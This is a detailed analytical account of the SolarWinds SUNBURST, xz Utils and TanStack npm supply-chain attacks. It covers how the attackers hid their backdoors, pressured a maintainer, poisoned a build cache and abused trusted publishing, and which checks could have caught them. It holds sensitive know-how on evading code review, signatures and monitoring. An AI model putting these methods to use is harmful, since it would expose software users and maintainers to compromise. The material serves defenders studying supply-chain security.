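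After the disclosure, FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy took control of `avsvmcloud.com` and used the shutdown command to disable remaining copies of SUNBURST. This could not remove any other access the attackers had already gained.

Once the attackers had working passwords for a network, they preferred to use those and routinely removed their backdoors. They also forged identity tokens, which let them pose as legitimate users. An investigator who arrived months later might find no malicious program running.

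### Why the safeguards did not stop it

The attack passed through several of the checks between the source code and the user's machine, and most of those checks worked as intended.

*Source review.* The attackers put their malicious version of `InventoryManager.cs` in the project folder only while a build was running and did not modify SolarWinds' source code repository, so a reviewer could have read every change in the repository without finding it. Customers had even less chance of spotting it, because Orion is commercial software and they received only the compiled program.

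SolarWinds signed Orion after building it, so the attackers did not need to steal the signing key. This made the build server a better target than the company's download site, even though a password for the site was visible in a public code repository. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the researcher Vinoth Kumar had warned SolarWinds about the password in November 2019. An attacker with that password might have been able to replace an update on the site, but the replacement would not have carried a valid SolarWinds signature.

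Administrators downloaded the update from the real SolarWinds website, and its signature was valid. Its hash would also have matched any hash the company published, because SolarWinds would have computed that from the backdoored file. Customers who followed the usual security advice and installed updates promptly were more exposed than those who had fallen behind.

Antivirus programs look for known malicious code and suspicious behaviour. SUNBURST was new and made up a small part of a large, genuine component. An automated test that ran the component for a few minutes would have detected nothing unusual because of the backdoor's two-week delay. Eckels and colleagues believe the backdoor's checks helped it go unnoticed for seven months.

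SolarWinds' advice may also have helped the attackers. The day after FireEye's announcement, Krebs on Security pointed out a support page warning that SolarWinds products might not work properly unless customers exempted the products' folders from antivirus scans and certain Windows restrictions. A post on the company's user forum, *Any updates files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion*, shows that by April 2021 SolarWinds had replaced this with a notice that the advice was under internal review. The current version, SolarWinds' *Files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion Platform products* (2018), last updated in January 2025, says such exemptions are unnecessary and tells organisations to assess files before excluding them.

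The advice was probably not decisive, because antivirus companies did not know what SUNBURST looked like until December 2020, and a scan of the exempted folders before then would most likely have found nothing. The exemption would have mattered more if the attackers had later put better-known tools in the same folders, or if the customer's security software could detect odd behaviour as well as known files.

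*Network monitoring.* People expect a network management server to exchange a lot of traffic with other machines. SUNBURST formatted its reports to look like data from the Orion Improvement Program, and the attackers hid their commands among the long identifiers in ordinary-looking web responses. The backdoor waited a random time between DNS requests, sometimes as long as nine hours. When the attackers logged in to a victim's network directly, they mostly used IP addresses in the victim's country, and they gave their servers names copied from the victim's machines.

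Blocking the traffic would have worked better than monitoring it. SolarWinds notes that customers who ran Orion on servers without Internet access were safe from SUNBURST, because the backdoor could not reach the attackers. Many other customers could probably have limited their Orion servers to a short list of outside addresses, though setting up and maintaining that list would have taken some work.

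### How many organisations were affected

SolarWinds counted up to 18,000 customers who had downloaded an affected version, and early news reports often gave this figure as the number of organisations hacked. Some of these customers never installed it, and others installed it on servers with no Internet access. On most of the remaining servers, the backdoor seems to have stayed in its first, passive stage.

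In May 2021 SolarWinds estimated, from a sample of DNS records, that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, less than 1% of the downloads. The company had an interest in a low number, but the US government also concluded that the attackers had pursued only a small fraction of the 18,000.

The official counts cover the whole campaign, including victims whom the attackers reached by routes other than the Orion update. In early January 2021 US agencies said they had found fewer than ten government agencies with further malicious activity on their systems, as TechTarget reported. In February Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* calls the Orion update only "one of the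 initial access vectors". The attackers also guessed passwords and broke into some networks through companies that sold cloud services to the victims.

CISA estimated that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, according to a podcast summary from the investment firm a16z citing the *Wall Street Journal*. If the same share applied to Neuberger's total of roughly 109, about 76 victims would have been directly connected to SolarWinds. This calculation is rough because CISA made its estimate before Neuberger gave those totals, but it suggests that SolarWinds' "fewer than 100" and the government's "about 100 companies" are compatible.

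The attackers could have activated the backdoor on any server that contacted their domain, so each of the other customers still had to find out whether its own backdoor had been activated.

### How investigators found the backdoor

FireEye was itself one of the victims. On 8 December 2020 it announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. FireEye employees working from home logged in with a password and a code sent to their phone. The chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that security staff noticed the intrusion when they saw that one employee had two phones registered, asked about the second, and learned that the employee had not registered it.

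A suspicious phone registration exposed the attackers, and investigators found the backdoor only by working backwards from it. They traced the intrusion to FireEye's Orion server, where they found the earliest signs of the break-in. They then took the Orion software apart and found SUNBURST in the signed component.

The US Justice Department had come close to discovering the attack months earlier. In April 2023 the journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that the department had noticed unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. It brought in Mandiant, then part of FireEye, and Microsoft. Suspecting that hackers had exploited a flaw in Orion, the investigators contacted SolarWinds, but its engineers found no such flaw. The inquiry wound down in July, and the department bought Orion a month later.

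This report is well supported. The department confirmed to *Wired* that the incident and the investigation took place. In January 2021, SolarWinds also disclosed that it had investigated suspicious activity with a customer and two outside security companies, without finding the cause. It did not name the customer or the companies, but its description fits the department's case. SolarWinds also mentioned a second incident, in November 2020, that it had likewise failed to trace to a backdoor.

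In effect, the Justice Department detected the attack about six months before FireEye's announcement but did not recognize what it had found. The investigators seem to have looked for an accidental flaw that outsiders had exploited. SUNBURST was not in the source code, so to find it they would have had to examine the compiled component or compare it with a clean build.

### Would an independent rebuild have exposed the swap?

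Rebuilding the component on an uninfected machine and comparing the two versions would very probably have exposed the attack. The source code in the repository and the compiler were both clean, so the rebuilt version would not have contained SUNBURST. The versions would have differed by a whole section of code, far more than the few bytes a time stamp changes. An ordinary rebuild with the same compiler would have been enough, without diverse double-compiling.

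The second machine would have had to be out of the attackers' reach. SUNSPOT looked for every Orion build on its server, so a repeat build there would have contained the same backdoor and matched the first. The attackers had also spent months inside SolarWinds' development systems with stolen credentials, and might well have infected a second build server if it had accepted the same passwords.

Customers could not have run the test, because they did not have the source code. SolarWinds would have had to run it or give the code to someone who could.

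Making Orion's build reproducible would also have helped. Compilers for C#, the language of the altered file, can write a time stamp and a random identifier into each program unless developers turn this off. Two untampered builds would then differ every time, and staff might get used to ignoring mismatches. Even so, anyone who decompiled a clean build and the altered one into readable source and compared them closely would have seen the added section.

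SolarWinds adopted a form of this test after the attack. It said in May 2021 that it was building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. An attacker would now have to corrupt all three in the same way. Other companies later adopted provenance standards. Neither measure would catch malicious code already in the repository, because every build would contain it.

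### The case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* quotes internal documents, including a 2018 presentation in which Brown wrote that the current state of security left the company "in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets". The SEC also alleged that in June 2020, while investigating an attack on a customer, Brown had called it "very concerning" that the attacker might be planning to use Orion in larger attacks. The date suggests that the attack on the customer was the Justice Department incident.

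In July 2024 the judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the SEC's claims, including those about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack. He let the SEC keep pursuing a fraud claim over a statement about security practices that the company had published on its website before the attack became known.

The two sides told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle. Instead, on 20 November, the SEC agreed to drop what remained of the case "with prejudice", meaning it cannot bring the same claims again. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) describes the ending as abrupt. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC says only that it acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against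 SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agreement does not address what may have changed since July. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had misled investors about its security.

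## The maintainer: the xz Utils backdoor

Unlike the SolarWinds intruders, who had to hide from the company's developers, the attacker behind the xz Utils backdoor became one of the project's developers. The attacker, who may have been one person or several, helped with the project for about a year under the name "Jia Tan", became one of its two maintainers, and in February 2024 released a version containing the backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

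Xz Utils includes a library, liblzma, that other programs can load to compress and unpack files. Linux distributions rely on xz Utils to unpack the software they install, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it. Yet Lasse Collin had maintained xz Utils since 2009 largely alone and without pay. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) estimates that only about ten people were active on the project's chat channel.

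### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Cox, who had published Thompson's compiler backdoor the year before, reconstructed the social side of the attack in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan's first patch, or proposed change to the code, arrived on 29 October 2021 and added a settings file for text editors. The second came a month later and fixed an apparent obstacle to reproducible builds. Both patches were harmless, as were many later ones.

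In April 2022 a correspondent named "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long. Collin had already accepted four of them. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for the delays and said that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Kumar wrote in June that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He added that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy but urged him to hand over part of the work, because "the community desires more". On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

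The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the Internet, not even in data stolen from hacked websites, which is unusual for real programmers. Cox concludes that the attacker probably invented these people to push Collin into sharing control, though the evidence is circumstantial.

The pressure may only have hastened a decision Collin was already considering, since Jia Tan was doing useful work. After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's changes one by one and published his notes on the project's website, Tukaani. He marked most of the changes "OK". He also recalled an addition he had thought useless but accepted only because Jia Tan kept insisting.

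Control then passed over in small steps:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Collin adds Jia Tan to the project's organisation on GitHub, the site that hosts the code |
| November 2022 | Collin sets up a shared address for bug reports and names Jia Tan as a maintainer |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan puts changes into the repository directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time, version 5.4.2 |
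| January 2024 | Jia Tan moves the project's web page to GitHub and gains control of it |

Jia Tan was active elsewhere too, writing more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). One of them, in November 2021, replaced a text-printing function in the library libarchive with a less safe one, and the maintainers accepted it. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, call this the first suspicious change but are unsure whether it was related to the xz attack.

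By March 2024 the attacker was close to becoming a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, a more valuable position. Collin had proposed listing Jia Tan alongside himself in that role. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm.

### From a test file to the login server

The attacker split the backdoor in two. The public repository contained the harmful code in unreadable form, and only the files that distributions downloaded contained the instructions for using it.

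On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several test files to the repository. A compression library needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it can handle them. Two of the new files contained the backdoor and a script to install it, both compressed and scrambled, but these files did nothing by themselves.

The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a *release archive*, or tarball, a single file with everything needed to build the program. Its contents normally differ from the repository, because maintainers generate some of the build scripts in advance so that other people don't have to. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Kekäläinen, 2025) lists the differences for 5.8.1, a later, clean version. They include dozens of added files, including a 26,434-line configuration script.

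Jia Tan's archive included an altered copy of `build-to-host.m4`, a standard script that many projects use. The archives that GitHub automatically generates from the repository did not contain the file.

When someone built xz Utils from Jia Tan's archive, the altered script found the first test file, unscrambled it into a second script and ran that. The second script checked whether the build was for Linux on ordinary 64-bit PC processors, used the GNU compiler and linker, and was producing a package for Debian or for a distribution that uses the RPM format, such as Fedora. If any check failed, it left the build unchanged. Otherwise it extracted compiled code from the second test file and had the build include it in liblzma. The distributions' build servers were working properly throughout, following instructions that came with the source code.

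The hidden code also had to run at the right moment. Linux has a feature called *ifunc* ("indirect function") that lets a library contain several versions of a function and choose between them when a program starts. In June 2023, a contributor named "Hans Jansen" had proposed using it in xz Utils so that the library could pick the fastest way to compute checksums on each processor. Collin reworked the change and Jia Tan merged it. The backdoor replaced the code that chooses between versions, so it ran as soon as a program loaded liblzma.

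At that point the program was still filling in a table with the addresses of functions in other libraries. Programs with this protection make the table read-only once it is complete, but the backdoor ran early enough to change it. It redirected calls to `RSA_public_decrypt`, which checks cryptographic signatures during login, to the attacker's code.

The backdoor targeted the OpenSSH server, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify the server so that it notifies systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it is ready. The modified server loads a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this modification, so their OpenSSH servers were not exposed.

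Przymus and Durieux think it is still unclear whether the ifunc patches were part of the plot. Hans Jansen stopped being active on GitHub soon after submitting them, but Cox found that someone using that name asked Debian to adopt the backdoored version in March 2024. The request makes an innocent explanation for the patches hard to believe, though they could have been useful on their own.

### What the private key allowed

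A user who logs in with an RSA key sends the server a public key, which contains a very large number. The attacker's code checked that number for a hidden command. If the command came from the holder of the attacker's private key, the server ran it with full administrator rights before the login was complete. Przymus and Durieux add that the key holder could instead log in with any password. For everyone else, the backdoor apparently passed the request to the genuine function.

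Requiring a private key made the xz backdoor a big advance on Thompson's compiler backdoor, where anyone who took the code apart could read the password "codenih" and use it. Even someone who understood every line of the xz backdoor would not have had the key, so rival attackers could not have taken it over, and a defender could not have exposed it by sending trial commands to a server.

### What each safeguard missed

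*Code review.* A reviewer could see that Jia Tan had added test files, but not what was inside them. According to a note that had been in the project's test folder for years, many of these files were made by hand and so had no readable source. Freund, who found the backdoor, observed that none of the tests in 5.6.0 had been written for the two files. But Collin points out in his notes for Tukaani that the test script automatically tries to decompress every file in the folder, so adding a file without a new test would not have looked odd. Kekäläinen thinks that only another xz Utils developer could have noticed anything unusual about the change.

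The attacker also added `build-to-host.m4` to the repository's ignore list, which kept the file out of the repository. Collin still considers that setting correct, because the standard tools regenerate the file.

Readable code got past review as well. In late February Jia Tan added a stray full stop to a small test program that checks whether the system supports Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The full stop kept the test program from compiling, so the check would always report Landlock as missing. Cox could not tell what the change was for, since it affected the `xz` command and not the library that the login server loaded.

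Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzz tests on important open-source projects, feeding each program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In March 2023 Jia Tan asked to replace Collin as the service's main contact for xz Utils, and Collin approved. In July Jia Tan asked the service to turn off ifunc when testing xz Utils. According to Lins and colleagues, an automatic check labelled this request "ready to merge" because it came from a listed contact with a history of work on the project. Google accepted it soon afterwards.

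The stated reason for the change, that ifunc was incompatible with the testing tools, was genuine. The change probably made little difference, because the build script that activated the backdoor was not in the repository, so a fuzzer testing code from there would never have run it.

Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases, so the backdoored 5.6.0 archive had a valid signature. Debian added 5.6.0 to unstable, its development version, two days after its release. Jia Tan wrote privately to a Fedora packager to get it into Fedora 40. In March, Hans Jansen asked Debian to take the next version. Messages from several other email addresses with no online history supported the request, and Debian updated two days later.

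On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that detects improper use of memory, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions. The errors pointed to the function through which the backdoor started, and occurred because the backdoor expected a different arrangement of memory from the one it found. On 8 March, Jia Tan published a supposed fix that only diverted attention. The real fix came on 9 March, in new versions of the two test files. Jia Tan said that the originals had depended on random numbers from one computer and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 was released the same day.

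Gentoo users had meanwhile reported crashes in 5.6.0, which Cox attributes to an ordinary bug in the ifunc code. A real bug in the same area would have made the Valgrind errors easier to explain away.

### Freund's discovery

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on computers running Debian unstable were using too much processor time, and he had also seen Valgrind errors. He traced both to liblzma and reported the backdoor to a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

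The clue he measured was a delay of only about half a second. A failed login took about 0.3 seconds with the clean library and 0.8 seconds with the backdoored one, because the backdoor searched the program's tables of function names in memory for a specific function.

When Freund started the login server by hand, the delay disappeared. The backdoor checked its surroundings and stayed inactive if, for example, it seemed to be running from a terminal or under certain debugging tools. To get around this, Freund started the server with almost all of its usual settings removed. He then recorded the processor's steps with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where they diverged.

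At first Freund thought that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. When he found the same code in the original release archives, he decided not to report it to the xz project, since a maintainer seemed to be involved. He told Debian and a private mailing list for Linux distributions on 28 March, the day before his public message. In that message he stressed that he was not a security researcher and had not analysed all of the code.

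Kekäläinen guesses that without the half-second delay, the backdoor would have gone unnoticed for months or years. That seems plausible, although the Valgrind errors had already given developers another reason to look at the same function.

### How far it had spread

The backdoored versions were public for about five weeks. They reached Debian's unstable and testing versions, Fedora's development version Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta. Freund wrote that few distributions had adopted them yet, and mostly in pre-releases. Arch Linux and NixOS also shipped affected versions, but their login servers did not load liblzma. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March. Two days later it stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines, apparently in case the backdoor had affected them.

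An unrelated change to systemd might soon have made the attack useless. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop linking to liblzma, as part of a wider effort to reduce its dependencies. The project accepted the proposal on 5 March. Once distributions had adopted the change, the login server would no longer have loaded the backdoored library.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that this proposal hurried the attacker. It came five days after the release of 5.6.0, so it cannot have prompted that release, but systemd developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January. The proposal could still explain the push to get 5.6.1 into distributions in March.

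### Which checks would have found it

Comparing a build from the release archive with one from the repository would very probably have exposed the backdoor, if the test ran in an environment where the backdoor was active. An ordinary reproducible-build check would have missed it because every rebuild would have started from the same altered archive.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, tried the comparison on NixOS. NixOS first has to build xz Utils from the release archive, because the tools for building it from the repository depend on xz Utils. Once those tools were available, Malka built it again from the repository and compared the two copies of liblzma, which were identical for a clean version.

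The libraries built from the archive and the repository were also identical for the backdoored 5.6.1, because the attacker's script had checked for a Debian or RPM package build, found neither and done nothing. When Malka set the variable that the script used to detect an RPM build, the files differed. The library from the archive was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one from the repository, and it contained the function that starts the backdoor.

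The method depends on two conditions. The package must build reproducibly, as xz Utils did in all 17 versions of NixOS from 2017 to 2023 that Malka sampled. The test must also run in an environment that the attacker targeted. Debian or Fedora could probably have met the second condition with their normal package builds, but the test would have detected nothing on NixOS without Malka's prior knowledge of the attack.

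Another option is to make the archive reproducible, as PostgreSQL does, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository and check that it matches. This check would have exposed the altered script whether or not the backdoor was active. However, a project's maintainers have to set up reproducible archives and keep them working, and one of the xz Utils maintainers was the attacker.

Simply comparing the archive with the repository is less effective, because the two have many legitimate differences. Kekäläinen concluded that even a careful Debian packager could not have spotted the backdoor that way. The best clue in the altered script was its serial number, which was 30, while genuine copies had numbers such as 3. He thinks checking for such clues by hand would take an unreasonable amount of work. A program could compare standard scripts with their official copies with less effort, though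 it would have to allow for the many versions in circulation.

Vincent Bernat objected in *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a discussion among Debian developers, that if distributions had built directly from the repository, the attacker could have put the script there. The reply was that more developers now build and test from the repository than from archives. The script would have had more potential readers there, though it was hard to understand even for people who knew what they were looking for.

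#### Watching what the build reads

There is no obvious reason to use a program's test files while compiling it. *Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) introduces Foreman, a 177-line Python checker based on this observation. Someone lists the files each stage of a build may use, and Foreman reports any others the stage opens. Pappas and Gazzillo barred the compiling stage from the test folder and built the compromised version of xz Utils. Foreman reported exactly the two files that contained the backdoor.

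The result depends on a well-chosen rule. xz Utils legitimately opens its test files during configuration, before compiling, so extending the ban to that stage would have produced dozens of false alarms. Pappas and Gazzillo also knew where the backdoor was when they wrote the rule. Still, someone could reasonably have written it beforehand, and it requires no knowledge of the backdoor's code. An attacker who expected the rule could try hiding the code in a file that the compiling stage is allowed to read.

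#### AI tools and automated testing

In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) gave AI models the compiled liblzma from versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0. The models described each of the 79 functions that had been added, removed or changed, and scored how sensitive its behaviour was. They then assessed the update using the five highest-scoring functions. GPT-5 classified the update as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini also ranked the backdoor's functions among the top five, but classified the update as harmless when using its own descriptions. It classified the update as malicious when given GPT-5's descriptions instead.

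This method needs no source code, so the differences between the archive and the repository would not have mattered. But someone would have had to give the models a library built with the backdoor active. The models may also have been trained on public accounts of the xz attack, which would make the test easier than a new case.

In a broader test with malware that Udeshi and colleagues planted in six other projects, GPT-5 mini caught at most 64% of the infected updates. When it raised an alarm, it was right 98% of the time. But the test contained three infected updates for every clean one, so these figures imply false alarms on about 4% of clean updates. At that rate, a distribution would get roughly 400 false alarms from 10,000 clean updates. Newer models may well do better, but even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when real backdoors are so rare.

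Fuzz testing can detect backdoors as well as crashes. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs. It raises an alarm if an input makes the new version, but not the old one, request an unusual combination of services from the operating system. In ten-minute tests, Lily caught planted backdoors in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on whole releases.

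Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily could have stopped three earlier attacks, including one on the file server vsFTPd, whose backdoor opened when a username contained ":)". They do not make this claim about xz Utils. A fuzzer can generate two particular characters at random, but it has practically no chance of producing a command that only the holder of a private key can make. They suggest the attacker may have restricted fuzz testing for a different reason. Testing services report which code their tests never reach, and a new stretch of unreachable code might have made someone curious.

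#### Looking at projects and people

Some proposals aim to identify vulnerable projects before they are attacked. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives xz Utils the maximum score, 1.0, for how heavily important Debian packages depend on it, but only 0.21 for the popularity of its community. Such scores could help a distribution decide which projects to spend time on. They would not have identified the backdoor, and this assessment came after the attack.

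Lins and colleagues discuss requiring a second person to approve every change and requiring new maintainers to prove their identity. A second approval would have helped only if the reviewer had been independent of the attacker and able to examine the test files. Proof of identity would have made the pseudonym harder to sustain, but criminals can steal identities or bribe people who have real ones. Requiring it could also endanger developers of privacy software in countries that punish such work. Paying maintainers would give them more time for review and, Lins and colleagues argue, make them more expensive to bribe.

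### Attribution and surviving copies

"Jia Tan" is presumably a pseudonym. Freund considered whether someone had broken into an honest maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely because the maintainer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. In his review, Collin also found no sign that anyone had forged the authorship of changes.

Some people looked for clues to the attacker's location in the time zones recorded with the changes. Collin warned that many of these clues have ordinary explanations. For example, one change that aroused suspicion was in his name because he had done much of the work, and Jia Tan had credited him as they had agreed. The time zones are also weak evidence because a programmer can set a computer's clock to any zone.

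Collin removed ifunc from xz Utils and published clean releases on 29 May 2024. A long-standing contributor to Gentoo became the second main maintainer. According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin was writing an article on how the backdoor got into the releases and what people could learn from it. In August 2026 the page still described the article as unfinished.

The two malicious test files remain in the history of the public repository. Removing them would have meant rewriting the history to leave out eight changes, and the project decided against it. The files may be flagged by antivirus programs but are harmless without the altered build script, which was never in the repository. GitHub and the project's website no longer offer the backdoored archives. When Malka wrote in March 2025, however, an archive with both the files and the script was still available from the NixOS cache, where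 he got the copy for his test.

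## The release identity: malicious packages with valid provenance

The signature on the backdoored Orion update showed that SolarWinds had approved the file, but customers had no record of how the company had built it. After that attack, software projects began to publish build records and to replace long-lived passwords with temporary credentials. On 11 May 2026, an attacker got past both measures and published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. Every version had a genuine record showing that it came from TanStack's own release process.

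### Defences that spread after SolarWinds

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts and pronounced "salsa", is an industry standard for protecting software on its way from source code to finished package. Its introduction cites SolarWinds as one of the attacks that showed the need for it. The current version, SLSA's *Build*, defines four levels:

| Build level | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
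| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A provenance record of how the developers built the package | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

The SolarWinds attackers swapped a source file during the build, so only Level 3 is meant to deal with that kind of attack. A level also applies to only one build, so a program that meets Level 3 can contain dependencies that meet no level.

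The standard advises relying on a few well-protected build platforms and checking automatically that each package came from one of them. It describes trusted computing bases, the Orange Book's term for the parts that a system's security depends on, as "unavoidable".

Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software. Developers used to keep a private key for years, during which someone could steal it. With Sigstore, the signing software creates a new pair of keys for each signature and presents a token that proves which person or build is asking. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the public key to that identity. The software signs the file and discards the private key. Sigstore also keeps a public log of signatures, which developers can check for any they did not expect.

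The third defence, *trusted publishing*, controls who may add new versions of a package to a registry such as npm, which has offered it since July 2025. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes how it works. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and *workflow* (a file of automated steps that GitHub runs) may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent password to steal. npm also adds a provenance attestation automatically, according to *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026).

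### What an attestation proves

An npm attestation links the hash of one file to a repository, a workflow and a build platform. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, code with access to that workflow's identity obtained a signature for that file. This helps against impostors, because a stranger who uploads a package with a similar name cannot produce an attestation that names TanStack's repository.

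At Level 2, however, a valid attestation does not prove that the workflow's own instructions produced the file, that the file matches the source code, or that the source code is harmless. Any code that gets into the workflow while it runs may be able to obtain the same signature.

### How an outside contribution reached the release process

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by editing a copy of its repository and opening a *pull request*, which asks the maintainers to accept the edits. GitHub can run a workflow to test the proposed code automatically, but it usually waits for a maintainer's approval if the contributor is new. The `pull_request_target` trigger skips this approval and runs the workflow with the main project's privileges. The trigger is fine for tasks such as labelling requests, but TanStack also used it to measure how each change would affect the size of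 its packages, which required building and running a stranger's code.

TanStack's *Postmortem* reconstructs the attack:

1. On 10 May the attacker copied the TanStack repository and renamed the copy, so that it would be harder to find in a search for copies.
2. The next morning the attacker opened a pull request with the title "WIP: simplify history build". The size-measuring workflow started by itself and ran the attacker's code.
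3. The code placed altered files in a cache, where workflows keep downloaded dependencies so that later runs don't have to fetch them again. It stored them under the label that the release workflow would look for.
4. Two minutes after GitHub saved the cache, the attacker emptied the pull request of changes, closed it and deleted the branch. The altered cache remained.
5. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix. This started the release workflow, which loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code.
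6. The release workflow had permission to request an identity token for trusted publishing. The attacker's code read the token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

The maintainer accepted another change about a minute after the first, and the second run went the same way. The two runs published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC.

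Whoever wrote the size-measuring workflow had seen part of the danger. A comment in the file described the job that built outside code as untrusted, with read-only permissions. But read-only permissions do not cover the cache, which GitHub's software writes with a separate credential, and the project's release workflow shared a cache with the untrusted job. A reviewer checking the permissions would have found the right setting and could easily have concluded that the job was safe.

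The researcher Adnan Khan had already described this type of cache attack in 2024. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces an earlier attack on Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, to the same trigger followed by a contaminated cache.

The project's stored source code stayed clean, as it had at SolarWinds. But the TanStack attacker needed only an ordinary GitHub account and an unmerged pull request, not the months that the SolarWinds attackers had spent inside the company's network.

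The attestations were valid because GitHub had issued the token to a real run of the real release workflow. Sigstore handled that token as it would for any release. SLSA's response to the incident (2026) confirms that the attestations gave the correct build platform, repository, workflow and branch. A customer who compared all four with the expected values would have accepted the malicious packages.

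### How the attack came to light

The attacker's code broke TanStack's tests, so the release workflow skipped its normal publishing step and ended with the status "failure". But the attacker's code had already published the packages. TanStack considers the failure lucky, because if the tests had passed, the normal step would have produced cleaner-looking packages and the attack could have continued unnoticed for hours.

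TanStack had no alarm for packages published by a failed run. Its maintainers heard about the attack from an outside researcher, who posted an analysis on the project's public issue page and informed npm. The security company Socket phoned soon afterwards to confirm it. TanStack gives the delay as about 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the report at about 19:50, 24 minutes after the last malicious release and 29 after the first. Either way, this was far quicker than the months it took to discover SUNBURST.

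Removing the packages took longer. npm does not normally let publishers delete a package that others depend on, so TanStack could only mark the 84 versions as deprecated and ask npm to remove them. People could still install them until npm did.

### How the worm spread

The packages contained a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. Installing an affected version was enough to start it, because npm then ran setup scripts from dependencies automatically. The worm searched the computer for passwords and keys to cloud services, GitHub, npm and remote servers. It sent them through the file-sharing network of an encrypted messaging app, so investigators had no attacker's server to shut down.

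The worm then found the victim's other npm packages and published new versions of them with the same malicious code, so each infected maintainer could spread it to the users of several more packages. According to SLSA, it reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

The TanStack attack was part of a longer campaign that the attackers called "Mini Shai-Hulud". heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that Socket dates the start of the campaign to 29 April 2026 and suspects a group known as TeamPCP.

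#### One missed credential at Grafana

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was among the victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records that the malicious code first ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 on 11 May. That was roughly a minute after the first malicious packages appeared on npm, so even a warning within 20 minutes would have come too late.

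Grafana replaced the credentials it believed the worm had stolen, but missed one. On 14 May an attacker used that credential to start copying all of Grafana's repositories, and published a ransom demand the next day. The company, whose security team learned of the demand on 16 May, refused to pay.

Most of Grafana's code was already public. The private repositories held internal tools, parts of its cloud service, and business contacts' names and email addresses. Grafana found that the attacker had not reached customers' production systems, and Mandiant, a security company it hired to check, found no evidence of tampering with the code Grafana delivers to users. Grafana still froze non-critical changes for more than a week, scanned 1,200 repositories and audited 280 connected applications.

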